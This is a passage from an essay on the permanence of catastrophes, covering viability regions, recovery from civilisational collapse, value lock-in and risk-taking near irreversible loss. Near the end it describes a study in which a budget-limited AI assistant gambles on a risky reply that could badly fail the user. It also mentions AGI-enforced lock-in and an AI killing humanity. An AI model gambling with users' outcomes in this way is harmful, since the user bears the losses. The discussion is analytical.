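In one of Heitzig and colleagues' models, a dirty and a clean technology make the same product, such as electricity. Each becomes cheaper with experience, measured by everything it has produced so far. Write x₁ for dirty experience and x₂ for clean experience, both in years of maximum demand, and y₁ and y₂ for current output. With the paper's parameters, competition gives

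y₁ / y₂ = (x₁ / x₂)^2.5

By default, the technology with more experience sells more, gains still more experience and eventually takes the whole market. The management option is a subsidy that halves the cost of clean production and so divides the right-hand side by 32. A state is desirable if dirty output without the subsidy is below a limit, which we can set at half of maximum demand.

The shelter is every state with x₁ < x₂. In these states, clean output is already larger and its lead grows without intervention, so dirty output never reaches the limit. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the dirty technology eventually dominates unless there is intervention.

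With the subsidy in place, the ratio x₁/x₂ falls as long as y₁/y₂ is smaller than x₁/x₂. Since y₁/y₂ is then (x₁/x₂)^2.5 / 32, this holds if x₁/x₂ is below 32^(2/3), or about 10.1. The upstream therefore contains the states in which the rival has less than about ten times the clean technology's experience, because the subsidy can still rescue the clean technology from there, whereas above that ratio it only slows the rival's takeover.

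An upstream state is in the glade if the path from it under the subsidy never leaves the desirable region. From x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, for example, dirty experience never rises above 2.13, and every state with x₁ below about 3 is desirable, so this state is in the glade. Beyond the ten-to-one line, undesirable states are in the trench and desirable ones are in the abyss.

| Dirty experience | Clean experience | Dirty output now (share of maximum demand) | Region |
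|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14% | Shelter |
| 2 | 1 | 36% | Glade |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | Undesirable but recoverable |
| 2 | 0.1 | 41% | Abyss |
| 20 | 1 | 79% | Trench |

Dirty output in the abyss is only slightly higher than in the glade, and much lower than in the recoverable state with 20 and 10. A government that looked only at current output would wrongly worry more about the recoverable state than about the abyss. Still, the subsidy can't be delayed indefinitely, because every year without it brings the recoverable state closer to the ten-to-one line.

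### Five dilemmas

A model of two competing plants has lakes, unlike this model. Each plant improves the soil for itself and spoils it for the other. Permanent limits on harvesting can keep the less productive plant's yield just above an acceptable minimum. Protecting the more productive plant until it takes over would make the limits unnecessary, but harvests would be too small during the transition because the soil would suit neither plant. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted desirability and eventual safety the lake dilemma.

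*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) adds that some lakes have a time limit. The system eventually leaves these lakes whatever anyone does, so nobody can put off the choice for ever.

The glade dilemma arises if the glade is nicer than the shelter. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a fairground ride built like a pendulum. Riders prefer hanging at an angle to hanging straight down, but an engine has to hold them there. If it fails, they swing fast enough to get sick. A more serious case is reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth instead of cutting emissions. If a crisis interrupted the programme, the Earth would warm very rapidly. Heitzig and colleagues think a world relying on such a programme could be either a glade or a lake.

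The other three dilemmas concern moves between places that may all be good. A port is a region within which one can move freely. In a harbour, one can do so without leaving the desirable region, and in a dock, one can do so without leaving the shelters.

- In a port dilemma, a better place lies down a one-way passage, so one gives up flexibility for desirability. Clearing land for industrial farming may raise welfare but lose species for good.
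- In a harbour dilemma, the way to a better or more flexible place leads through undesirable states. Settling other planets could widen humanity's options but be extremely costly at first.
- In a dock dilemma, the way leads through states that are desirable but unsafe. A promising new technology with unknown side effects is an example.

The classification doesn't settle any of these. Someone whose first priority is to avoid the worst will head for the shelter from either a glade or a lake, while someone who cares most about living well without interruption will stay in the lake. Which of them is right depends partly on how likely management is to fail, and the classification doesn't include that likelihood.

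### How close is recovery?

One has to be in a recoverable state, and preferably well inside the upstream, because being near a recoverable state isn't enough. A boat 1.9 km above the waterfall can no longer escape, even though it is only 100 metres from water where it could have. How far inside the upstream a state lies could be measured by its distance from the point of no return, the time it takes to reach a shelter, or the cost of getting there.

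These measures can give conflicting results. The table shows three recoverable states of the energy model, assuming the subsidy starts immediately and continues until clean experience overtakes dirty.

| Dirty experience | Clean experience | Ratio (no return above 10.1) | Years to shelter | Total subsidy (model's units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1.1 |
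| 200 | 185 | 1.1 | 17 | 0.5 |

The youngest industry is closest to the point of no return but recovers fastest, because a few years of output exceed everything it produced before. The oldest is furthest from that point and recovers most slowly, since it has to make up 15 years' worth of output. It is also the cheapest to rescue, because experience has lowered the price of its product so much that even a large share of that price is little money.

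Which measure to use depends on the danger. If a sudden rush for coal might add to dirty experience, the ratio matters most. If there is a 2% chance each year that the government abandons the subsidy for good, time matters most. The chance that the subsidy ends before the industry reaches the shelter is 11% for the youngest industry and 29% for the oldest. If the budget is limited, cost matters most, since a government with only 0.6 to spend can rescue the oldest industry but neither of the others.

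Béné and colleagues' time of crisis gives yet another result. It counts only time spent outside the desirable region, so it is zero for the youngest industry, which stays in that region all the way to the shelter.

Distance has two further problems. First, it depends on the units. Kittel and colleagues rescale their variables to fit an infinite range into a box, which changes every distance but leaves each state in the same region. Second, the edge can move. Heitzig and colleagues give a one-variable example, x′ = x³ − r x, in which the shelter reaches from −√r to √r. If r falls from 1 to 0.25, the upper edge moves from 1 to 0.5, so a system that stays at 0.6 is no longer in the shelter. They suggest treating a shrinking shelter as an early warning.

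### Unknown dynamics and chosen limits

The regions are only as reliable as the description of the system. Heitzig and colleagues show how much can depend on one parameter, using a model of the people and forest of Easter Island. Every state is part of an eddy if management can double the rate at which people harvest the forest, but there are only abysses and trenches if it can raise the rate by at most 40%. An analyst who overestimates what people are able to do could therefore mistake an abyss for an eddy. An analyst could also make this mistake by assuming that people will do something they are able to do but won't.

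Somebody also has to choose the desirable region. In the plant model, lowering the minimum acceptable harvest from 0.65 to 0.45 turns the lake into a second shelter, even though the plants and soil haven't changed. Part of the dilemma remains, because reaching the more productive shelter still means going through some bad harvests. Viability theory avoids putting a number on every future, but much of the disagreement about values returns when people decide which states count as desirable.

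### Computing the regions

In models with one or two variables, drawing a few paths is often enough to find the regions. For larger models, Kittel and colleagues use an algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre. It places a grid over the possible states and works out where each action could take the system from each grid point in a short time. It then deletes every point from which no action leads to a remaining point, and repeats this until there are no more points to delete. The remaining points approximate the viability kernel. Running the algorithm with only the default dynamics gives the shelters, and a similar procedure that works backwards from the shelters gives the upstream.

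The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten variables need 10^20.

Kittel and colleagues apply the method to a three-variable model of atmospheric carbon, world economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. A state is desirable if carbon dioxide stays below about 450 parts per million and output stays above its level in 2000. Management can halve economic growth from 3% to 1.5% a year, or halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels. The algorithm puts the world of about 2015 in a lake with a time limit. Cheaper renewables would lead to a shelter, but only after a temporary breach of the limits. Low growth would avoid the breach but lead to a backwater, where management would have to restrain growth for ever.

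A later analysis of the same model with a different method put the same starting point in a glade. In both analyses, a shelter can be reached from that point, but they differ on whether getting there requires a breach. Kittel and colleagues say their answer depends on how fine the grid is. The model is also far too simple to settle the question for the real world.

The grid method's errors are usually dangerous, because the approximate kernel tends to include states from which the system cannot stay acceptable. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes a more cautious alternative, which is to find a smaller set and prove that, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside the set. Every state in such a set is certainly in the kernel. This method may leave out many safe states, but it won't classify an unsafe state as safe.

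### Adding chance

In the basic theory, a state is either in the kernel or not, which works badly when accidents are always possible. For example, Sound and Damaged would both count as abyss because the Hole is eventually certain from either, even though it takes longer to reach on average from Sound.

One remedy is to plan for the worst case. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) counts a state as viable only if a single strategy keeps the epidemic within its limits in every scenario under consideration. The strategy can respond to events as they happen, but it must be chosen before anyone knows which scenario will occur. Adding scenarios can shrink the set of viable states, called the robust kernel, but never enlarge it, and including even one disaster that no strategy can prevent leaves the kernel empty.

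Stochastic viability requires only a high enough probability of staying within the limits for a given period. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an asteroid impact that nobody can prevent. The robust kernel is empty, but the chance of avoiding an impact for a century is about 90.5%. If there are no other dangers, a state can pass a 90% test for 100 years, but it fails the same test for 200 years because the chance falls to about 82%.

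The time to recovery can be random too. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) defines it as the time after which the system stays acceptable, which is infinite in scenarios where that never happens. One can then compare strategies by their chance of recovery within, say, 20 years. Kittel and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the shelter-to-trench classification to future work. Even in that version, all acceptable states would count as equally good, so choosing the best strategy would still require putting values on them.

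## How permanent real catastrophes would be

In the energy model, a government could calculate the ratio beyond which no subsidy would work. Nobody can calculate such a threshold for extinction, a collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny, but we can still ask, for each, what would prevent escape and how good the evidence is that this obstacle would last.

### Extinction

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to bring it back. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider the chance of humanity evolving a second time to be tiny.

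As Bostrom allowed, another intelligent species might evolve after human extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that one would build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the chance that nobody ever replaces us is 25%. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction is then worth only a quarter as much as it would be if nobody could replace us.

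This reasoning doesn't cover every kind of extinction. A disaster that killed most other mammals too would set evolution back much further. An AI that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, which might leave no room for another species. How bad that would be in the long run depends on how the AI's civilisation compares with ours.

### The case for recovery from collapse

Roman's *Theories and Models* reports that the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By this definition, societies have collapsed many times, including the western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya cities, and people later built complex societies in both regions. But these cases are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse today, because none of the societies depended on industry and the collapses were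 regional, so neighbouring peoples kept their crops, crafts and writing.

Opinions about whether civilization would recover already move large sums of money towards or away from work on collapse, according to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She considers extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if a catastrophe killed half of humanity without major damage to infrastructure or the climate. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) report her view that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. She also expects most catastrophes to leave some regions largely unharmed.

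A population of 300 growing by 1% a year would take about 1,700 years to reach eight billion. At 0.1%, it would take about 17,000 years. Ladish (2020) expects a much faster recovery, within a few decades to a couple of centuries, and thinks it would depend more on states than on archives of knowledge, because individuals lack the resources to rebuild. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, also considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, according to his comment on the video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*.

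Survivors of a collapse would have a long time to recover, which is probably the best argument that they would. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on average if only natural causes could end it. If survivors had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a new industrial revolution, they would have about a 90% chance of doing so before natural causes wiped them out. If the yearly chance were one in a million, they would have only an 8% chance. A collapse is therefore likely to be permanent only if something blocks recovery for far longer than the 5,000 years of recorded history.

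### What could block recovery

A small population could be one obstacle to recovery. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that populations don't automatically grow, and that technological progress depends on having enough people. The Scientific Revolution may also have been partly luck, so it might not be repeated. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing that vaccines and electricity are possible, but after some centuries their descendants might no longer be able to read the books that explain how to make them.

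Resources are the most discussed obstacle. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) argues that every civilisation uses up the easiest fuels and ores, so the next one has to work harder. Burning coal destroys it as a fuel. Copper and phosphorus still exist after use, but industry and farming scatter them. Much of the metal people have refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years.

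Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rebuilding might instead be easier, because so much useful material would be lying around. Arepo agrees that this would help, but thinks the effect is small and mostly lost if rebuilding takes more than a few centuries. If Ladish is right about the speed of recovery, survivors could take steel and copper from the ruins, but if recovery took 5,000 years, they would find mostly rust. This weakens the argument from time, because the conditions for recovery could get worse while they wait. On the other hand, ruins contain little fuel in any case, and a long wait would let forests regrow and provide wood for charcoal, though it is uncertain whether charcoal could replace coal.

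### Repeated collapse as a Markov chain

Even a full recovery would bring back the weapons that made collapse possible. Arepo's essay simplifies an earlier set of Markov chains that include this danger. The chains have seven states:

- extinction
- a struggle for survival
- preindustrial society
- industrial society
- a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has no self-sustaining colonies
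- settlement of several planets
- settlement of several star systems, which counts as safe

Extinction and safety are the absorbing states. In the simplest chain, the transition probabilities stay the same after every collapse, while in another they depend on how many collapses have already happened. The most detailed chain also includes years of progress through the time of perils, so it can account for smaller setbacks. For example, if the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, a depression that sets progress back ten years lowers the chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce humanity's long-term prospects by a fifth, the depression reduces them by about 0.4%.

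These chains came without estimates of the probabilities, but Arepo's later essay suggests some for the time of perils. If it lasts N years and the yearly risk of collapse is h, the chance of getting through is (1 − h)^N. Arepo assumes that scarcity multiplies N by a factor f, called friction, after each collapse. For the kth civilisation, the chance is

p_k = (1 − h)^(N × f^(k−1))

In one of Arepo's scenarios, the time of perils lasts 155 years and the yearly risk is 0.3%. Our civilisation has already survived 80 of those years, counting from 1945, so it has an 80% chance of surviving the other 75. A second civilisation would have to survive all 155 years, so its chance would be 63% even with no added scarcity, and 52% if friction is 1.4. More than half of the drop from 80% to 52% therefore comes from having to start again.

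But a second civilisation might not be the last. Suppose 10% of collapses lead to extinction or permanent stagnation, and the rest lead to another time of perils. Without friction, the chance W of eventual success from the start of a new time of perils satisfies

W = 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.9 × W

so W is 94%. Right after a collapse, the chance is 0.9 × 94%, or 85%. Our own chance today, including later attempts, is 80% + 20% × 85%, or 97%. A collapse now would therefore cost about 12% of our prospects. The table repeats the calculation for higher friction.

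| Friction | Success of the second attempt, if there is one | Eventual success after a collapse | Share of today's prospects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 85% | 12% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 71% | 25% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 83% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

At a friction of 4, a collapse counts as existential if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, but not if the threshold is 90%. At a friction of 16, a collapse is practically as bad as extinction, even though no single obstacle makes recovery impossible.

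Arepo doubts that anyone can estimate friction even to within orders of magnitude. The results also depend heavily on the yearly risk. At a risk of 0.1%, a second civilisation with a friction of 4 would have a 54% chance of getting through, while at 1.6% even our own first attempt would have only a 30% chance. The model assumes that this risk is the same for every civilisation, but people who knew about an earlier collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology. The calculation shows that scarcity could make a collapse nearly irreversible, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it would.

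### What would keep a regime in power

Some people could still end a tyranny, but if it is locked in, they probably never will. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A locked-in feature can still vary, as when a society is locked into an endless cycle of booms and busts. MacAskill adds that it should also count as lock-in when a ruler could change course but never does.

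So far, every tyranny has ended or is still young. MacAskill's argument is that future technology could remove the usual causes of change.

| What has changed societies so far | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Indefinite lifespans, or digital copies of a ruler |
| New generations have different values | The ability to choose the values of new people and AIs |
| Soldiers and officials disobey | AI police and armies |
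| New inventions upset the balance of power | A level of technology at which little remains to discover |
| Rivals invade | A single world power, or territory that is easy to defend |

The most detailed proposal uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution. It also stores copies of the original AGI in several places, which can check whether the working systems still have the same goals as they learn and change. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

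Another proposed mechanism is the settlement of space. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that whoever first holds a star system might be able to keep it against a much stronger attacker. The distances are enormous, targets would be hard to hit, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. The first division of the stars might then last indefinitely.

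A regime could pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Such a regime may never fall if its risk of failure keeps shrinking. If that risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

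### Objections to lock-in

One objection to the idea of lock-in is that history has always been turbulent. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows that past turbulence doesn't rule out lock-in, but it doesn't show that history will settle as the ball does.

Some critics think the idea depends on an old view of AI as a program with one fixed goal, and doesn't fit systems that learn or copies of human brains. MacAskill's examples include a digital copy of Stalin, so a fixed goal isn't essential. But a brain copy might change its mind over a million years, as a living person might. The AGI version relies on checking new systems against a stored original, so people would have to give the original the right goal and recognise when a later system had drifted from it. If they failed, something other than the constitution they wrote might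 become permanent.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it matters much less for the size of the loss, since the Earth will only stay habitable for about that long.

*Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. These figures are judgements about technologies that nobody has used in this way, so they deserve less confidence than estimates of asteroid impacts.

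### Persistent states

Extinction and lock-in are both examples of what Greaves and MacAskill call a persistent state. This is a set of detailed states the world could be in at one moment, such that once the world enters the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* called this an "attractor state". The newer term is clearer because an attractor in mathematics also draws in nearby states, which this definition doesn't require.

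Present actions can have very lasting effects if the world may soon settle into one of two or more persistent states, some better than others, and we can change the odds. Human extinction is one such state, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that human survival is another. Their other examples are worlds under different superintelligent AIs, whose goals might last as long as civilisation does. The earlier draft also discussed world governments, which would have no outside rivals, and damage from climate change, though it left open whether that damage would be permanent or a harmful period of adjustment.

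The expected time in a state can be long even if the world will probably leave it soon. A regime with a 99% chance of falling within a decade and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected duration of about ten million years.

The forum discussion *Surely "lock-in" implies stability and persistence?* adds the objection that a large civilisation might persist while its norms and institutions drift unpredictably between good and bad. If the good and bad periods roughly cancelled out, its survival would be a lasting effect with an expected value close to zero.

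### Events that cancel a difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how long a difference we make would last. Suppose we do something that causes civilisation to exist 1,000 years from now when it otherwise would not. That difference would end if civilisation were later destroyed anyway, or if a new one arose in the world where ours had died out. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". Once either happens, it no longer matters whether our action succeeded.

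If these events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that stays on Earth and produces the same value v every year, the expected value of an action that raises its chance of existing by p is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from year 1,000, which counts as t = 0, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for a cancelling event.

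Tarsney assumes that civilisation produces the equivalent of 6 billion years of healthy life per year. If r is 1 in 1,000, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average, so ensuring that civilisation exists is worth 6 trillion healthy years. If r is 1 in 1,000,000, it is worth 6 quadrillion, a thousand times as much.

The value of a realistic action is much smaller. Tarsney estimates, very cautiously, that spending $1 million on reducing existential risk raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. That gives 0.12 healthy years at the higher rate and 120 at the lower one. He assumes the same money spent on public health in poor countries would give 10,000 healthy years.

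In another version of the model, humanity starts to settle the stars in 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the expected healthy years from $1 million in both versions.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
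| 1 in 1,000,000 | 120 | 470 billion |

With settlement, the value rises by a factor of about 140 billion, because a civilisation that lasts longer also reaches more stars. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so lasting ten times as long gives roughly 10,000 times the value. At that rate, the value would rise by a factor of a trillion over the whole range, but the settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and find far fewer stars beyond it.

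Spending on existential risk beats spending on public health if the rate r is below about 1 in 7,400 with space settlement, or about 1 in 80 million without it. These thresholds rest on Tarsney's deliberately low estimates. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a future civilisation on Earth produced 100 times as much value as today's, r would only need to be below about 1 in 170.

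### Both sides must last

How long extinction makes a difference depends on both the chance of losing civilisation and the chance of regaining it. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year, and an empty world has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of producing a new one. The difference between the two worlds then lasts about 999 years on average, compared with 1,000 years if extinction were completely irreversible. Making extinction permanent adds only 0.1% to the value of avoiding it, because the surviving civilisation would probably die out long before a new one arose in the empty world. If both chances were 1 in 1,000,000, making extinction permanent would double the value of avoiding it.

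Likewise, if a free world would probably fall to another dictator within a few centuries, preventing a particular dictatorship has much less long-term value, however firmly that dictator would have held power.

Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 but finds no good way to narrow it further. Suppose r has a 99% chance of being 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of being 1 in 1,000,000. The expected duration of the difference is then about 11,000 years, and 91% of it comes from the 1% chance of the lower rate. Tarsney points out that this kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for working on the long-term future, but makes that case depend on small probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people distrust.

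### Inferring permanence

Long duration is weak evidence that a condition is permanent, as with the survivors who had not rebuilt after 500 years. A dictatorship with a 3% chance of falling each year has about a 5% chance of surviving its first century. Surviving a century is therefore fairly good evidence that a dictatorship's yearly chance of falling is below 3%, but little evidence that it is below 1%. Equally good evidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000,000 would require the dictatorship to survive for about three million years.

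An explanation of what prevents escape can be stronger evidence that a catastrophe is permanent. For human extinction, the explanation is about as strong as it could be, since no humans would be left to reproduce. The explanation for collapse depends on facts about fuels, metals and population that researchers could study much more closely, and the explanation for lock-in depends on machines that nobody has built.

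A catastrophe that kills all observers leaves nobody to record it, so any species that looks back over its history will find that it has never gone extinct, whether the danger was large or small. Tarsney raises a similar problem about the return of civilisation. The main evidence that intelligence can evolve is that it evolved here, but any species able to ask the question would find the same on its own planet, even if such planets were extremely rare. There is therefore little direct evidence for MacAskill's estimate that another species would probably replace us.

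The fossil record of other mammals avoids part of this problem, because it includes species that died out. Greaves and MacAskill cite average lifespans of between half a million and six million years for mammal species. But these figures may be a poor guide to how long humans will last, because none of those species had nuclear weapons or could deflect an asteroid.

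## The best policy close to an irreversible loss

An irreversible catastrophe can be worth risking if the chance of it is small enough and there is enough to gain. People accept a small risk of death every time they drive to a party. The more they stand to lose, the smaller the chance has to be.

### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose someone in a state worth V can take a gamble. With probability q they fall into a hole worth H. Otherwise they gain g and carry on as before, so their prospects are worth V + g. The expected value of the gamble is (1 − q)(V + g) + qH, which is higher than V as long as q is below

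q* = g / (V + g − H)

In the earlier example, Sound was worth 65 and the Hole 0. For a gain of 5, the limit is 5/70, or 7.1%. When a better chance of recovery raised the value of Sound to 85, the limit fell to 5/90, or 5.6%. The gain and the Hole are the same in both cases, so the limit is lower because the second person has more to lose.

| Situation | V | H | Largest risk worth taking for a gain of 5 |
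|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with better recovery | 85 | 0 | 5.6% |
| Sound | 65 | 0 | 7.1% |
| Damaged | 45 | 0 | 10% |
| The ledge (no way back to Sound) | 16 | 0 | 24% |
| Sound, with a hole worse than nothing | 65 | −35 | 4.8% |

None of this assumes that anyone dislikes risk. The formula compares plain averages, and someone who also minded the uncertainty would accept less.

A better future justifies less risk when the gain is a fixed size. If the gamble would instead make the whole future 10% better, g grows in proportion to V, and with H at 0 the limit is 9.1% whatever V is. The same odds can therefore be acceptable for a permanently better world but not for a sum of money.

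The formula also assumes that V is known and that the offer comes only once. If similar offers keep coming, V depends on how one will respond to them later. Solving the Bellman equation can account for this, because it gives the values and the best choices together.

### Playing safe when things are improving

Chen's model, in which an agent meets catastrophe at position zero, includes a growth case as well as the decline case described earlier. In the growth example, the safe option gains 1 point every time. The risky option gains 24 points with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, an average gain of 5.1. The agent's reward each period is the number of points gained or lost, the discount factor is 0.95, and the catastrophe is worth −100. The Bellman equation for position S is

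V(S) = max { 1 + 0.95 V(S + 1), 0.65 [24 + 0.95 V(S + 24)] + 0.35 [−30 + 0.95 V(S − 30)] }

with V(S) = −100 whenever S is zero or less. The first expression is the value of playing safe and the second is the value of gambling.

Chen finds that the best policy is to play safe in the 30 positions nearest the edge and gamble everywhere else. A loss from position 30 or below is fatal, but a loss from position 31 leaves the agent at position 1, from which it can climb back one point at a time. Someone who looked only at the next period would always gamble, since 5.1 is more than 1. The penalty of 100 shapes the best policy, but an agent who follows that policy never incurs it because they never reach zero.

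Solving the equation with these numbers gives a value of about 29 at position 1, 39 at position 16, 61 at position 31 and 80 at position 61. The value rises by 10 over the first 15 points, by 22 over the next 15 and by only 19 over the 30 after that, a curve Chen describes as S-shaped. The curve gets steeper up to position 31 because each safe step brings the profitable gambles one period nearer. Beyond that, extra distance adds less and less value, though small bumps recur every 30 points because each further 30 points can absorb one more loss. Far from the edge, the value approaches 5.1/0.05, or 102, the value of gambling for ever if there were no edge.

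This policy is best only if the penalty for catastrophe is large enough. At position 1, playing safe is worth about 29 and gambling about 3. If catastrophe were worth 0 instead of −100, gambling once and then returning to the same policy would be worth about 36, so playing safe there would be a mistake. The climb to position 31 takes 30 periods, and at this discount rate a point received 30 periods from now is worth only about a fifth of a point today.

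### Why losses matter more than gains

Even far from the edge, a loss lowers the agent's value by more than a win raises it. Let u(S) be the shortfall, 102 − V(S). Where gambling is best, the Bellman equation becomes

u(S) = 0.95 [0.65 u(S + 24) + 0.35 u(S − 30)]

Far from the edge, each win multiplies the shortfall by some factor z. A loss is 1.25 times as large as a win and in the opposite direction, so it multiplies the shortfall by z^(−1.25). Substituting these factors gives 0.95 [0.65 z + 0.35 z^(−1.25)] = 1, so z is about 0.60. A win therefore cuts the shortfall by 40% and a loss raises it by 89%, which is about 2.23 times as much.

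For a win chance p, a discount factor β and a loss r times as large as a win, Chen's general formula is

λ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where β [p z + (1 − p) z^(−r)] = 1 and z is between 0 and 1

If wins and losses are the same size, λ is 1/z, which is always more than 1. With β at 0.95, λ is 1.55 for a win chance of 55%, 2.14 for 65% and 4.34 for 80%. λ rises with the chance of winning because the danger then falls faster with distance from the loss, so a step back towards the loss matters much more than another step away.

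The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Chen doesn't claim that the model explains this, and the match with 2.23 depends partly on which odds one chooses. But the model does show that someone can weigh losses more heavily than equal gains without any bias, because losses bring them closer to a point from which they can't return.

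The ratio can overstate how cautious the agent should be, though, because the asymmetry changes the best choice only near the edge. At position 271, the shortfall is only about a quarter of a point out of 102. A loss there still matters 2.23 times as much as a win, but neither changes the agent's prospects much, and gambling remains the best choice.

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of settings and reports the same general pattern in all of them. Adding random noise as large as half a typical loss to every move changed the ratio by less than 10%. A simple learning program that wasn't given the odds reached nearly the same values by trial and error, but it had half a million attempts and could restart after each catastrophe.

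### Gambling when every option leads to ruin

In the decline case, the choice is between a certain loss of 16 points and a gamble that wins 30 or loses 50. The safe option is better on average and is the best choice in most positions, but in the 16 positions nearest zero the best policy is to gamble.

At position 10, the safe option leads to catastrophe immediately. The gamble has a 60% chance of doing the same, but a win takes the agent to position 40. The agent can then take two safe steps, to 24 and then 8, before having to gamble again, so a win postpones the catastrophe by at least three periods. Chen sets the value of the catastrophe at −100,000 in this example, which makes playing safe at position 10 worth about −95,000 and gambling about −87,000.

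Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect, after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. In all 69 decline settings Chen tested, the best policy was to gamble in the positions nearest the edge. In these settings the gamble can only delay the loss, and the delay has value only because the agent discounts the future. The case for gambling would be stronger if a win could lead to lasting safety. An operation with a 60% death rate can be a reasonable choice for a patient who will otherwise die within days, although it would be absurd for a healthy person.

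The formula for q* supports the same conclusion. When ruin is nearly certain, V is hardly better than H, so even a small gain justifies a large risk. Whether humanity is in such a position is a separate and much harder question.

A short horizon can have the same effect even when the available options are good on average. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It has three possible replies:

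- Asking for more detail always gains 1.
- A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 90% and otherwise loses 20, an average gain of 7.
- An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with probability 95% and otherwise loses 100, an average gain of 4.5.

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the budget is 10 and only one round remains, the assistant can't lose more than 10. With losses capped at 10, the extreme answer is worth 9 and the moderate one 8, even though the extreme answer's worst outcome is much worse for the user.

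With a low budget and many rounds to go, the agent should instead ask harmless questions until its budget is larger. Once the budget is large enough, it should choose whatever has the highest average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain this pattern by two opposing effects. Limited liability, which means an agent cannot lose more than it has, favours risk, while the rewards available after survival favour caution and grow with the number of rounds left.

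Heavier penalties don't solve the problem. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change the choice of an assistant with a budget of 10, because it would still lose only 10. A larger reward can work if it is for an action that never leads to the bad outcome, such as asking for more detail. The owner of a nearly bankrupt firm is in a similar position, since creditors bear any loss beyond what is left in the firm. In the formula, V − H may be much smaller for the person taking the gamble than for everyone else affected by it.

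### An edge in an unknown place

Chen's agent knows exactly where the threshold for irreversible loss is, but economists who study natural resources usually assume that nobody does. They use the term "regime shift" for a sudden and lasting change in how a system behaves, as when a clear lake fills with algae or a forest turns into savanna.

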